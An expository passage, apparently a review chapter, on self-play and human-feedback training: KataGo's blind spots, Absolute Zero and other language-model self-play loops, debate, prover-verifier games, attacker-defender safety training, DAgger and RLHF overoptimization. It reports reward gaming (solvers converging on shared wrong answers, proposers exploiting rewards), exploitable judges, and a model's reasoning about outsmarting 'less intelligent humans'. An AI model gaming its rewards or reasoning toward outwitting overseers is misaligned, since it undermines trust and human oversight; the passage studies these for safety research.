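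This suggests that self-play can probably teach an agent to handle such positions. The agent more likely fails because self-play doesn't give it practice in them and its network generalizes too weakly to make up for the gap. A developer can add the missing situations by hand, but only after someone has discovered them.

### KataGo in 2026

In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples of them. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, since some combination of features will always be missing from the examples.

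According to the project's training site, KataGo released its first official version with transformer support in July 2026 and began moving self-play to transformer networks in late August. The developers made the change because the new networks are stronger and more efficient. Tseng and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect that the new architecture alone will remove the weakness.

The project's published ratings can't settle the question either, because they come from games between KataGo networks. A weakness that all the networks share would not lower any of their ratings.

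A human also beat KataGo in July 2026, apparently without using these attacks. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, meaning he started with extra stones on the board. Some analysts had thought he might need six. Shin had studied KataGo for months, and in the deciding game he focused on territory and avoided aggressive fighting.

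Shin remarked that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. Self-play may explain this, because KataGo's search normally assumes that the opponent will reply as KataGo would. A gamble therefore looks worthless if a copy of KataGo would see through it, even if a human might fall for it. Three games are too few to test this idea, and Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with the same handicap.

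### Why a perfect partner for itself can fail with others

An equilibrium strategy would have protected KataGo against any opponent. It offers no such guarantee in cooperative games, where an agent can learn to work perfectly with a copy of itself and still fail with every other partner.

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both drivers move to their own left or both move to their own right. Otherwise, they block each other. The two conventions work equally well.

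Now suppose an agent learns this task by self-play and starts with a 52% chance of moving left. Moving left then succeeds 52% of the time, because its copy also moves left 52% of the time, and moving right succeeds 48% of the time. If each round of training multiplies the probability of each choice by its success rate, and then rescales the two so that they add up to 1, a probability p becomes

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

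The chance of moving left rises from 52% to 54%, 58%, 65%, 78%, 93% and then 99%. The loop gain is 2 near 50%, so each early round roughly doubles the gap between this chance and 50%. If the agent had started at 48%, it would have learned to move right just as consistently.

Each agent passes its copy almost every time. But if each training run is equally likely to settle on either of two conventions, agents from separate runs will agree only half the time. If a task requires three independent conventions like this one, they will agree on all three only one time in eight. A developer who tests an agent only with its own copies will still see a nearly perfect score.

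More complicated games allow less obvious conventions. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Two copies of an agent could learn to use a hint about red cards as a signal to discard the oldest card, which would mislead a human who took the hint literally. In Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, an agent could treat a particular opening move as an offer of alliance that human players would not recognize.

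One remedy is to train the agent with partners from many separate runs. If half of them move left and half move right, no fixed choice succeeds more than half the time. The agent can do better only by watching which way its partner starts to move and following. This works if the partner shows its intentions early enough for the agent to respond, and if the training partners are varied enough to include habits like those of real people.

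Another remedy, called other-play, keeps agents from relying on arbitrary labels. In the road example, suppose there is also a marked passing place that both agents can recognize, and using it scores 0.8 because it causes a short delay. Ordinary self-play can settle on always moving left, which scores 1 when an agent plays with a copy of itself. In other-play, the simulator could randomly show one of the two agents a mirror image of the road. Always moving left would then succeed only half the time and score 0.5 on average, so the agents would learn to use the passing place, and agents from separate runs could cooperate.

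Developers can also use data from people to choose the convention. A few recordings of human drivers would show which side of the road they use, and training could penalize the agent for using the other side. If designers already know the rule, they can instead build a penalty for driving on the wrong side into the simulator, and separate training runs should then all learn the same side. Self-play is therefore more likely to produce a good partner where laws or physical limits leave few arbitrary choices than where people rely on unwritten habits that the simulator doesn't include.

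## Can language models improve by setting and solving their own problems?

A language model can write itself practice problems as easily as a Go program can play games, but scoring the answers is difficult. Go has rules that determine who won a finished game, but there are no such rules for deciding whether an essay is good or a legal argument is sound.

For some problems, developers can fill this gap with a verifier, which checks answers without relying on the model's own judgment. For example, a Python interpreter can run a program to show what it prints, and Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, can check every step of a proof. The model can then alternate between the roles of proposer, which sets problems, and solver, which answers them.

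### Self-play without a verifier

Where no verifier exists, a developer can use another model to score the answers. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a small Llama model. The proposer wrote instructions, the solver followed them, and a reward model, trained on human judgements, scored the results. Training rewarded the solver for high scores and the proposer for low ones, which made the game zero-sum.

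Some runs degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, even when code didn't help. The researchers had a copy of the original model rate each exchange on seven criteria, such as whether the request was clear and whether the response answered it. They added this rating to both roles' rewards and found that training could continue more or less indefinitely.

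In a test with a different reward model, GPT-4o judged the trained model better than the original in 40.6% of comparisons. The original would win only a third of comparisons against itself, with the rest being ties and losses. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions did about as well, at 40.9%. Self-play without the extra rating reached 40.1%, so the rating made little difference in this test. Unlike a verifier, GPT-4o may also share some of the reward model's preferences.

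Most researchers have preferred problems with a verifier. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* and found the work concentrated in areas such as programming and mathematics.

### The Absolute Zero loop

The best-known system of this kind is the Absolute Zero Reasoner, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Absolute Zero* (2025). Each of its problems starts from a short Python program, an input and the output that the program produces from that input. The solver sees part of this and has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples.

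1. The model, acting as proposer, sees a few of its own earlier problems and writes a different one. For the first two types of problem, this means writing a program and an input.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it fails, uses certain risky software packages, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the output becomes the correct answer.
3. The same model, acting as solver, tries the problem several times. If its success rate is r, the proposer's reward is 1 − r, except that it is 0 when the solver always fails or always succeeds.
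4. Python checks the solver's answers. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns −0.5, and a badly formatted one earns −1.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both roles' rewards, and the next round begins.

Python checks an answer by the result it produces, not how it is written. For example, if a program squares its input and outputs 9, the solver can give either 3 or −3 as the input.

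The proposer's reward is meant to favour problems that are neither trivial nor impossible. If the solver succeeds on 4 attempts out of 8, the reward is 0.5, and if it succeeds on only 1, the reward is 0.875. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, but it lowered the final accuracy by 2%.

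### Results and a safety concern

Zhao and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialized in code and trained it further using only Python problems it had set itself. Its average score on standard programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, and its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1. The average gain was larger for bigger models: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

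The 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, but that model had started from a general model rather than a coding one. When Absolute Zero started from the same general model, it scored 46.8, compared with 48.6 for the model trained on human-written problems. Self-play therefore came close to training on human problems here, but its lead depended on a better starting model. The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage of training, since the starting models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

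Most of the gain came without training the proposer. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the general model improved from 39.8 to 45.4, which was 80% of the full improvement. Chae and colleagues nevertheless call the proposer the critical component, because it writes harder problems as training goes on. Both findings could be true if a model can already write useful problems without being trained to, and training the proposer matters more in longer runs.

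Zhao and colleagues also report a safety concern. While reasoning about a problem, a version of their model based on Llama 3.1 wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and report several such cases. The sentence is weak evidence of a goal, because a language model can produce it by imitating its training text. But the verifier checked only the final answers, so the reward would not have discouraged such reasoning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that self-play still needs human oversight, even when people don't write the problems.

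### Does self-play add ability, or make existing ability more reliable?

A higher test score can mean that a model solves problems it could never solve before, or that it more often solves problems it used to get right occasionally. Researchers separate these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

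Training can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 60% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 6% to 30%. But with 200 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost always solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

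Chae and colleagues compared the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero coding models with their starting models in this way. The trained models did better at small k and the starting models did better at large k, though the second difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that self-play mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

Chae and colleagues also argue mathematically that self-play cannot find a solution to which the starting model gives zero probability. This limit rules out little in practice, because language models give nearly every string of text some probability. That probability can be so small that a solution never appears in a million attempts. If self-play makes such a solution common enough to find, users could reasonably call the result a new ability.

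Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) found some evidence in *GASP* that language models can improve by setting and solving their own problems. They collected 146 programming problems that their model had failed in all 100 attempts, both before training and at every checkpoint of three ordinary reinforcement learning runs. The released Absolute Zero model had also solved none of them. Across three runs, the model trained with their own version of self-play solved 11 at least once. It didn't solve them consistently from one checkpoint to the next, so it hadn't mastered them. With 100 attempts at each of many checkpoints, luck may also explain some of the 11.

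### Which matters more, the filter or the reward?

Self-play with language models often collapses, and most attempts to prevent this have changed the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (*Survive or Collapse*, 2026) tested whether the filter on problems matters more than the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in a loop like Absolute Zero's, in which the solver had to predict what a Python program would print.

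The filter ran each program twice and added it to the training pool only if it worked and gave the same output both times. With the filter off, every proposal the system could parse entered the pool.

They also compared a grounded reward, which uses the program's real output, with what they call an intrinsic reward, which uses only what the model itself produces. Under the intrinsic reward, the solver wrote 16 answers, and each earned a reward equal to the share of the 16 that matched it. If 12 answers matched, each of them earned 0.75, and an answer that matched no other earned 1/16.

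The proposer's reward was the share of the solver's eight attempts that were wrong. An attempt counted as wrong if it differed from the program's real output (in the grounded version) or from the output the proposer had claimed (in the intrinsic version).

Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight combinations, omitting the one with the filter on, an intrinsic proposer and a grounded solver. They repeated all seven in a simple control language, described below.

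| Filter | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, control language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Intrinsic | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
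| Off | Intrinsic | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, all runs improved greatly with the filter and fell almost to zero without it, whatever the reward. With the filter, a solver that was never told whether its answers were correct did nearly as well as one that was, probably because correct answers match one another while mistakes tend to differ. If 4 answers out of 16 are correct and the other 12 are all different, each correct answer gets four times the reward of each wrong one.

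### How agreement can reward bad problems

Without the filter, the training pool can include programs with no single correct output. For example, Python may print a set of words in a different order each time a program runs. The solver can't predict the order, but if all 16 of its answers list the words alphabetically, each earns the maximum reward of 1. On a well-defined but difficult problem, 10 answers might agree on the right output and 6 on a wrong one, for an average reward of 0.53. Training on agreement can therefore reward the solver more for the useless problem than for the well-defined one.

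A solver that has reached complete agreement also can't recover through further training. The training method compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so when all 16 answers earn the same reward, the model gets no signal to change. Pu and colleagues measured the difference between the agreement reward and the true accuracy. Without the filter, it approached 1 within about 200 training steps, which means the solver's answers almost always agreed and were almost always wrong.

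The grounded solvers failed for another reason. Their pool filled with programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the computer, so they learned little even from a reward based on the real output.

### Did a better-informed proposer make things worse?

When the filter was off and the solver learned from agreement, the run collapsed faster on Python if the proposer's reward was grounded. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that the grounded proposer wrote cleaner programs, which let the solver settle on a shared wrong answer more quickly.

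This explanation is hard to reconcile with their other claim, that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs. The paradox also concerns only how fast the runs collapsed, since both ended near zero. In the control language, the run with the grounded proposer ended with higher accuracy (0.38 compared with 0.18). The effect may be real on Python, but the evidence that it holds generally is weak.

### What the control language showed

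Python might have caused the collapse, because the model had seen a lot of it before and because Python programs can have ambiguous outputs. Pu and colleagues therefore designed a small language with 15 operations, such as adding two numbers or taking the larger of the two. Every valid program in it produces exactly one whole number.

Without the filter, the solvers that learned from agreement still got worse, so this kind of collapse can happen without ambiguous outputs. The grounded solvers stayed close to their starting accuracy of 0.53. Pu and colleagues explain that the language makes the filter redundant here because it cannot produce an ambiguous program.

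A grounded reward did prevent collapse when every problem had a definite answer, which limits their claim that no reward is enough without a filter. Small differences in this column of the table mean little, because accuracy measured on 150 test problems has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

### Loosening the filter

Pu and colleagues then let a fraction ε of the rejected programs into the pool, in the version where both rewards were intrinsic. At ε = 0.05, accuracy on new Python problems fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on new problems was still 0.651 at ε = 0.20, but it was 0.004 at ε = 0.40.

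A developer who watched only the test scores would therefore have had little warning. A broader average over several kinds of test was even less informative. At ε = 0.40 it was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, although the model had lost almost all of the skill it was practising.

The feedback loop probably made the bad programs more harmful. Pu and colleagues compare their result with a theory of imperfect verifiers, which predicts that a model trained on a fixed set of problems will keep learning at any ε below 1. In self-play, bad programs also affect what the proposer writes next, so the effect of a small error in the filter can grow.

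Loosening the filter partway through training hurt accuracy, even after a strict start. In one test, the researchers kept ε at 0 for 150 steps and then raised it to 0.05. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 in the run that kept ε at 0. Oddly, this was more harmful than using 0.05 from the beginning, so the outcome may vary a good deal between runs.

### Valid problems can still be useless

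A filter that runs programs removes broken problems but not repetitive or pointless ones. Pu and colleagues found that learning stalled even with the strict filter. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems were suitable for the pool, and the solver was mostly practising on old ones.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-Diverse* that false diversity limits improvement in R-Zero, an earlier system in which a model sets itself mathematics problems and treats its most common answer as correct. R-Zero penalizes problems that share too much wording with others in the same batch, but the model can avoid the penalty by reusing a problem from an earlier round or rewording one. For example, a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits requires the same steps as one about the wheels of different vehicles.

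In Li and colleagues' tests, R-Zero's average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 42.9 after five. The share of new problems that GPT-4o classified as repeats of old ones rose from 71% to 84%. The R-Diverse system keeps a memory of all earlier problems and penalizes new ones that resemble them. It also translates each problem into a short program that solves it and compares the programs, so that replacing rabbits with cars doesn't make a problem count as different. With both changes, the score kept rising for five rounds and reached 52.6. It was 49.6 without the memory penalties and the reuse of old problems, and 50.5 without the comparison of programs.

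In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a different problem in much longer runs. Their model wrote and proved theorems in Lean, which checked every proof. The goal was to prove as many of about 3,300 target theorems as possible. For each unproved target, the proposer wrote a related but easier theorem as practice.

When the proposer was rewarded only for difficulty, it drifted towards long, artificial statements. More than 80% eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. These theorems were valid, and the solver could prove many of them, but practising on them helped it little with the targets.

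Bailey and colleagues therefore added a third role, the Guide, in which a copy of the model scores each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. They multiply the difficulty reward by this score. For example, a theorem that the solver proves in a quarter of its attempts has a difficulty reward of 0.75, but if the Guide gives it 0.2, the proposer earns only 0.15. After about 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each.

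The Guide made a fairly small difference. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. Showing the proposer an unsolved target seems to have mattered more. Self-play with neither the targets nor the Guide did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems.

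The solver can also stop the proposer from learning. With one common training method, the solver became so predictable that its attempts at a given theorem either all succeeded or all failed. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it had almost nothing to learn from.

### Anchoring the loop in real problems

Jana and colleagues also use real problems to guide the proposer. They show the proposer one of the 146 unsolved programming problems and prompt it for an easier version, which they accept if the solver succeeds on 30% to 70% of attempts. They then prompt it for a harder version of the easier problem, without showing the original again. One original problem involved moving through a grid of magnets, where being next to a magnet stops all movement. The easier version was to find the largest open area in a maze.

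With 20 attempts at each problem on a programming test, a model trained with guided self-play solved 33.7%, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero and 33.1% for reinforcement learning on real problems. Combining guided self-play with real problems gave 34.5%. These differences are small, and Jana and colleagues used the same test to choose the best checkpoint from each of their runs, which tends to inflate the chosen checkpoint's score.

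Examples from people also help make the problems more varied. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples, the most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, had the equivalent of 12 kinds. Drawing examples from a whole collection of human-written tasks raised the figure to 29. This experiment tested prompting, not training, but it suggests that recent models still produce a narrow range of topics without examples.

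### Where the findings conflict

Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter, not the reward, determines whether self-play is stable. Bailey and colleagues, however, had a perfect verifier for proofs and still needed to change the proposer's reward. The two groups mostly measured different failures. Pu and colleagues' models lost a skill they already had when trained without a filter, while Bailey and colleagues' model kept its skill but stopped improving. A good filter can prevent the loss of existing skill without ensuring further progress.

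R-Diverse is harder to reconcile with Pu and colleagues' results, because it improves for five rounds without a verifier. Its solver learns from majority answers, which is close to the agreement reward under which their solver collapsed. One possible reason is that R-Diverse keeps only problems on which roughly 30% to 80% of the answers agree, which excludes the unanimous answers on which the other solver got stuck. The runs may also be too short to show a collapse, since five rounds give the solver only 75 training steps, while the collapse on Python took about 200 to complete. A longer run of R-Diverse would help decide between these explanations.

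The studies also disagree about how much training the proposer helps. Training it added only 1.4 points in Absolute Zero, but when Bailey and colleagues left their proposer untrained, the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer could write and ran out of useful problems. So an untrained proposer may be good enough for a short run, but in a long one it has to improve with the solver, which gives it more opportunity to exploit its reward.

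All these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't settle how much self-play would help the largest current models.

### Debate

Researchers have also proposed using self-play to make models safer or their answers easier to check. In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a judge who may know less than either of them picks the winner. Suppose the question is whether a 200-page contract allows a tenant to leave early. One copy argues that it does, and the other quotes the clause that forbids it. The judge can then decide by reading one clause instead of the whole contract.

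Debate works if lies are easier to expose than to defend. The main objection is that training rewards whichever copy of the model convinces the judge. If the judge prefers long or confident arguments, both copies will learn to produce them. An equilibrium strategy would protect a debater from losing the judge's vote, but the judge may still vote for the wrong answer.

Yu and colleagues gave nine model judges 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge. The models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%. When they were given explicit criteria for a good answer, it rose to between 64% and 84%. Such criteria therefore help considerably, but judges still make many errors that a debater could learn to exploit. The tests did not involve debates, where an opponent might point out some of these errors.

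### Prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game trains one model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. The verifier estimates whether each solution is correct. In some rounds, the prover must write a wrong solution that looks right. The verifier learns to catch these, and the prover learns to present its correct solutions so that the verifier accepts them. Zhao and colleagues cite 2024 work that used such a game to make models' answers more legible.

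The verifier needs problems with known answers during training, or it could learn to accept whatever is easiest for the prover to write. Like the filter in Pu and colleagues' experiments, the known answers prevent the two models from converging on false answers. Researchers hope the prover will keep its clear style on problems whose answers nobody knows. But a solution that is easy for a small model to check may not be easy for a person to check, so the approach must also be tested on people.

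### Training an attacker and a defender together

In attacker-defender training, one role writes prompts meant to elicit harmful output, and the other tries to respond safely. A judge, usually another model, scores the result. If developers train the defender on a fixed list of attacks, it may learn to refuse those but remain vulnerable to new ones. When both roles learn together, the attacker keeps searching for prompts that still work. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), which Chae and colleagues cite, uses self-play to make models safer.

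The defender can win this game by refusing every request, so developers also have to reward helpful answers to harmless requests. The attacker can exploit its reward too. In Kuba and colleagues' experiments, the proposer, like an attacker, gained when the solver scored badly, and some of those runs ended in nonsense. An attacker that writes nonsense gives the defender no practice against the requests people actually make.

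KataGo remained vulnerable to new attacks even after nine rounds of training against an adversary, so this kind of training may leave gaps in a language model's defences too. Defending a language model is probably harder, because the defender must rely on a judge that can make mistakes, and there are far more possible prompts than legal moves on a Go board.

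## How does training with a human in the loop shape what is learned?

A person can teach a system by showing it what to do, by praising or criticizing what it does, or by choosing the better of two attempts. In all three cases, the system's behaviour affects what the person can teach it.

### Why a copied driver drifts off course

The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning. Developers record an expert at work, then train a model by supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each situation.

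Suppose a model learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver. Almost all the recordings show a car in the middle of its lane. When the model drives, it eventually steers slightly wrong and drifts towards the kerb. It has no examples of this, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too, which can take it further from anything in the recordings. This change in the model's inputs, caused by its own actions, is an example of auto-induced distribution shift.

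Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let a task last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε be the chance that the model π disagrees with the expert π* in the situations the expert meets. The model's total expected cost, J(π), then satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

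With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound allows up to 100² × 0.01 = 100 extra mistakes. A model can't make more than 100 mistakes in 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing. If errors didn't compound, the model would make one mistake on average.

The true number is often in between. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time, and a wrong prediction makes the following ones wrong until a second error cancels it. The expected number of mistakes is

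T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

At a 1% error rate, this gives about half a mistake over 10 steps and about 29 over 100 steps, so a task ten times as long produces more than 50 times as many mistakes.

### DAgger: let the learner drive and the expert correct it

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which uses the feedback loop to collect the missing examples.

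1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task itself. In some versions the expert takes a random share of the steps, and this share shrinks over time.
3. The expert labels every situation that came up with the action they would have taken, even where the policy did something else.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
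5. The process repeats from step 2, and at the end the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

When the policy drifts towards the kerb, the expert's labels show how to steer back. The next policy can recover from that mistake, but it makes new ones for the expert to correct.

The extra cost of a policy trained this way can grow in proportion to T instead of T²:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

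Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner gets into, and u is the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the extra cost is at most u. If the cost just counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, so the bound is one mistake. If the expert needs five costly steps to bring the car back, the bound is 5. But if one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be 100, and the bound is no better than the one for plain imitation.

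DAgger's full guarantee adds a small constant and requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT and the loss to be strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single minimum). Neural networks generally don't meet the convexity condition. The two error rates also measure different things. An error rate of 1% may be harder to reach on a collection full of near-crashes than on recordings of tidy driving.

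DAgger worked well in two video games. In a kart-racing game with a track floating in space, plain imitation didn't improve with more laps from a human expert, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed a recovery. DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the policy trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its data never showed how to get unstuck.

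### What DAgger asks of the expert

In its basic form, DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do in every situation the learner reaches, including ones the expert would never have got into. A planning program can do this easily. It is harder for a person, who in a driving task has to give steering commands for a car that doesn't respond to them, or label the recordings afterwards. DAgger also requires letting a half-trained policy drive, which is safe in a game but not on a road.

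*HG-DAgger* (2018) lets a person supervising a self-driving car decide when to take over. The person takes control when the situation becomes dangerous and steers until the car is safe again. The system learns only from these recoveries. This method assumes that people give better examples when they have uninterrupted control, and it relies on them noticing trouble in time. Alternatively, the robot can ask for help, but then it must detect when it needs it. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), each approach trades off safety, expert effort and the range of situations it covers.

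The expert can also be a model. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used a 30-billion-parameter model to teach models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix software bugs. Within each task, the student and teacher took turns at random, with the student gradually taking more turns, and the teacher supplied the label at every turn. The trained students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems on a standard test, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative training method. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) uses a simpler scheme in which the student begins each task and the expert model takes over at a random point.

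### Is the loop always necessary?

Later theory has weakened the case against plain imitation. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a model for giving the expert's action a low probability. They counted the runs in which the model disagreed with the expert at least once, instead of counting single steps. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model applies one rule at every step, the share of these runs shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, however long the task is. Each such run adds at most T, the number of steps, to the total loss, so the upper bound on the expected loss grows in proportion to T, as it does for DAgger.

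This is consistent with the T² bound, which takes a per-step error rate as given. Foster and colleagues show that longer demonstrations also contain more information, so a model can reach a lower error rate. But they assume the model can copy the expert exactly, and accept that correcting the model online probably helps in practice.

Robots face a harder version of the problem because their actions are continuous quantities, such as an angle or a force. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look well behaved. Demonstrations that are spread widely enough can prevent this growth. But if the physical system is unstable, no method can prevent it without interacting further with the system or the expert.

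### People grade on improvement

DAgger's expert gives the same label however good the learner is, but praise and criticism vary with the learner's performance because people tend to judge an action against what they have come to expect.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. The dog followed a script. In its first two attempts, it either crossed the forbidden squares ("bad"), took a detour ("alright") or took the best route ("good"). On the third attempt, every dog took the detour. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50, and the researchers compared ratings of the first step of the third attempt.

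| Earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The workers tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and criticize it otherwise. Individual ratings varied widely, and the difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage function,

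A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and then continuing as usual, and V(s) is the value of the learner's usual behaviour. Suppose three routes are worth 0, 6 and 10. If the dog usually takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of 6 and earns praise. If it usually takes the best route, the middle one has an advantage of −4 and earns criticism. Once the dog always takes the middle route, the advantage is 0, so the trainer stops commenting.

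An algorithm that treats a trainer's feedback as a fixed reward misinterprets changes in that feedback. When the trainer stops praising an action, the algorithm treats the action as worthless, and if criticism follows, it treats the earlier praise as a mistake. It may also learn to earn praise in a cycle, for example by repeatedly stepping off the path and being rewarded for coming back.

The researchers showed the problem with TAMER, an earlier method that learns a fixed reward for each action. They trained a robot to stay still near a ball by giving it many quick rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but when they gave it one small reward for this, it drove forward. If the first rewards had added up to 10, TAMER would treat a single reward of 1 as evidence that staying still was worth less than it had estimated.

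The COACH algorithm treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. Any positive feedback makes the action more likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. COACH learned five behaviours on a robot in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simplest. The only trainer was one of the researchers behind COACH, who used techniques it was designed to support, so the comparison favours COACH. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended the method to neural networks that learn from raw images in Minecraft.

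### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

People can't rate the millions of actions that reinforcement learning often needs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they judge a small sample, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements for the rest. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this to simulated robots and Atari games. The agent trained, people judged its behaviour, and the reward model learned from their judgements, all at the same time.

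1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system selects pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person picks the better clip in each pair.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the choices collected so far.

The reward model gives each clip a total score. The predicted chance that a person prefers one clip to another follows the Elo formula, with the clips' scores in place of players' ratings and α set to 1. If one clip scores one point more than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

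Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of clips because people found it easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent numerical scores. Comparisons may also reduce the problem MacGlashan and colleagues found, since the rater judges both clips at the same time. With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. It also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour.

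The policy's behaviour changes during training, so it soon does things that the early comparisons didn't cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots. The reward model probably learned from the early clips that missing the ball is bad, but not that scoring is good, because the clips included too little winning play. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

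Developers of language models use a slower version of the same cycle. They collect comparisons of the model's answers, fit a reward model, train the language model against it, and repeat the process with the new answers. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) names Claude and the Llama models as systems trained this way.

### Optimizing a fixed reward model too far

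If developers don't refresh the reward model, more training against it eventually makes the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the larger reward model's score, called the gold score, which they treated as ground truth.

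They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the optimized model gives every answer the same probability as the original model and grows as the two differ. With d = √KL, and the starting score set to zero, the gold scores followed two curves:

- **Best-of-n sampling:** R = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d(α − β log d)

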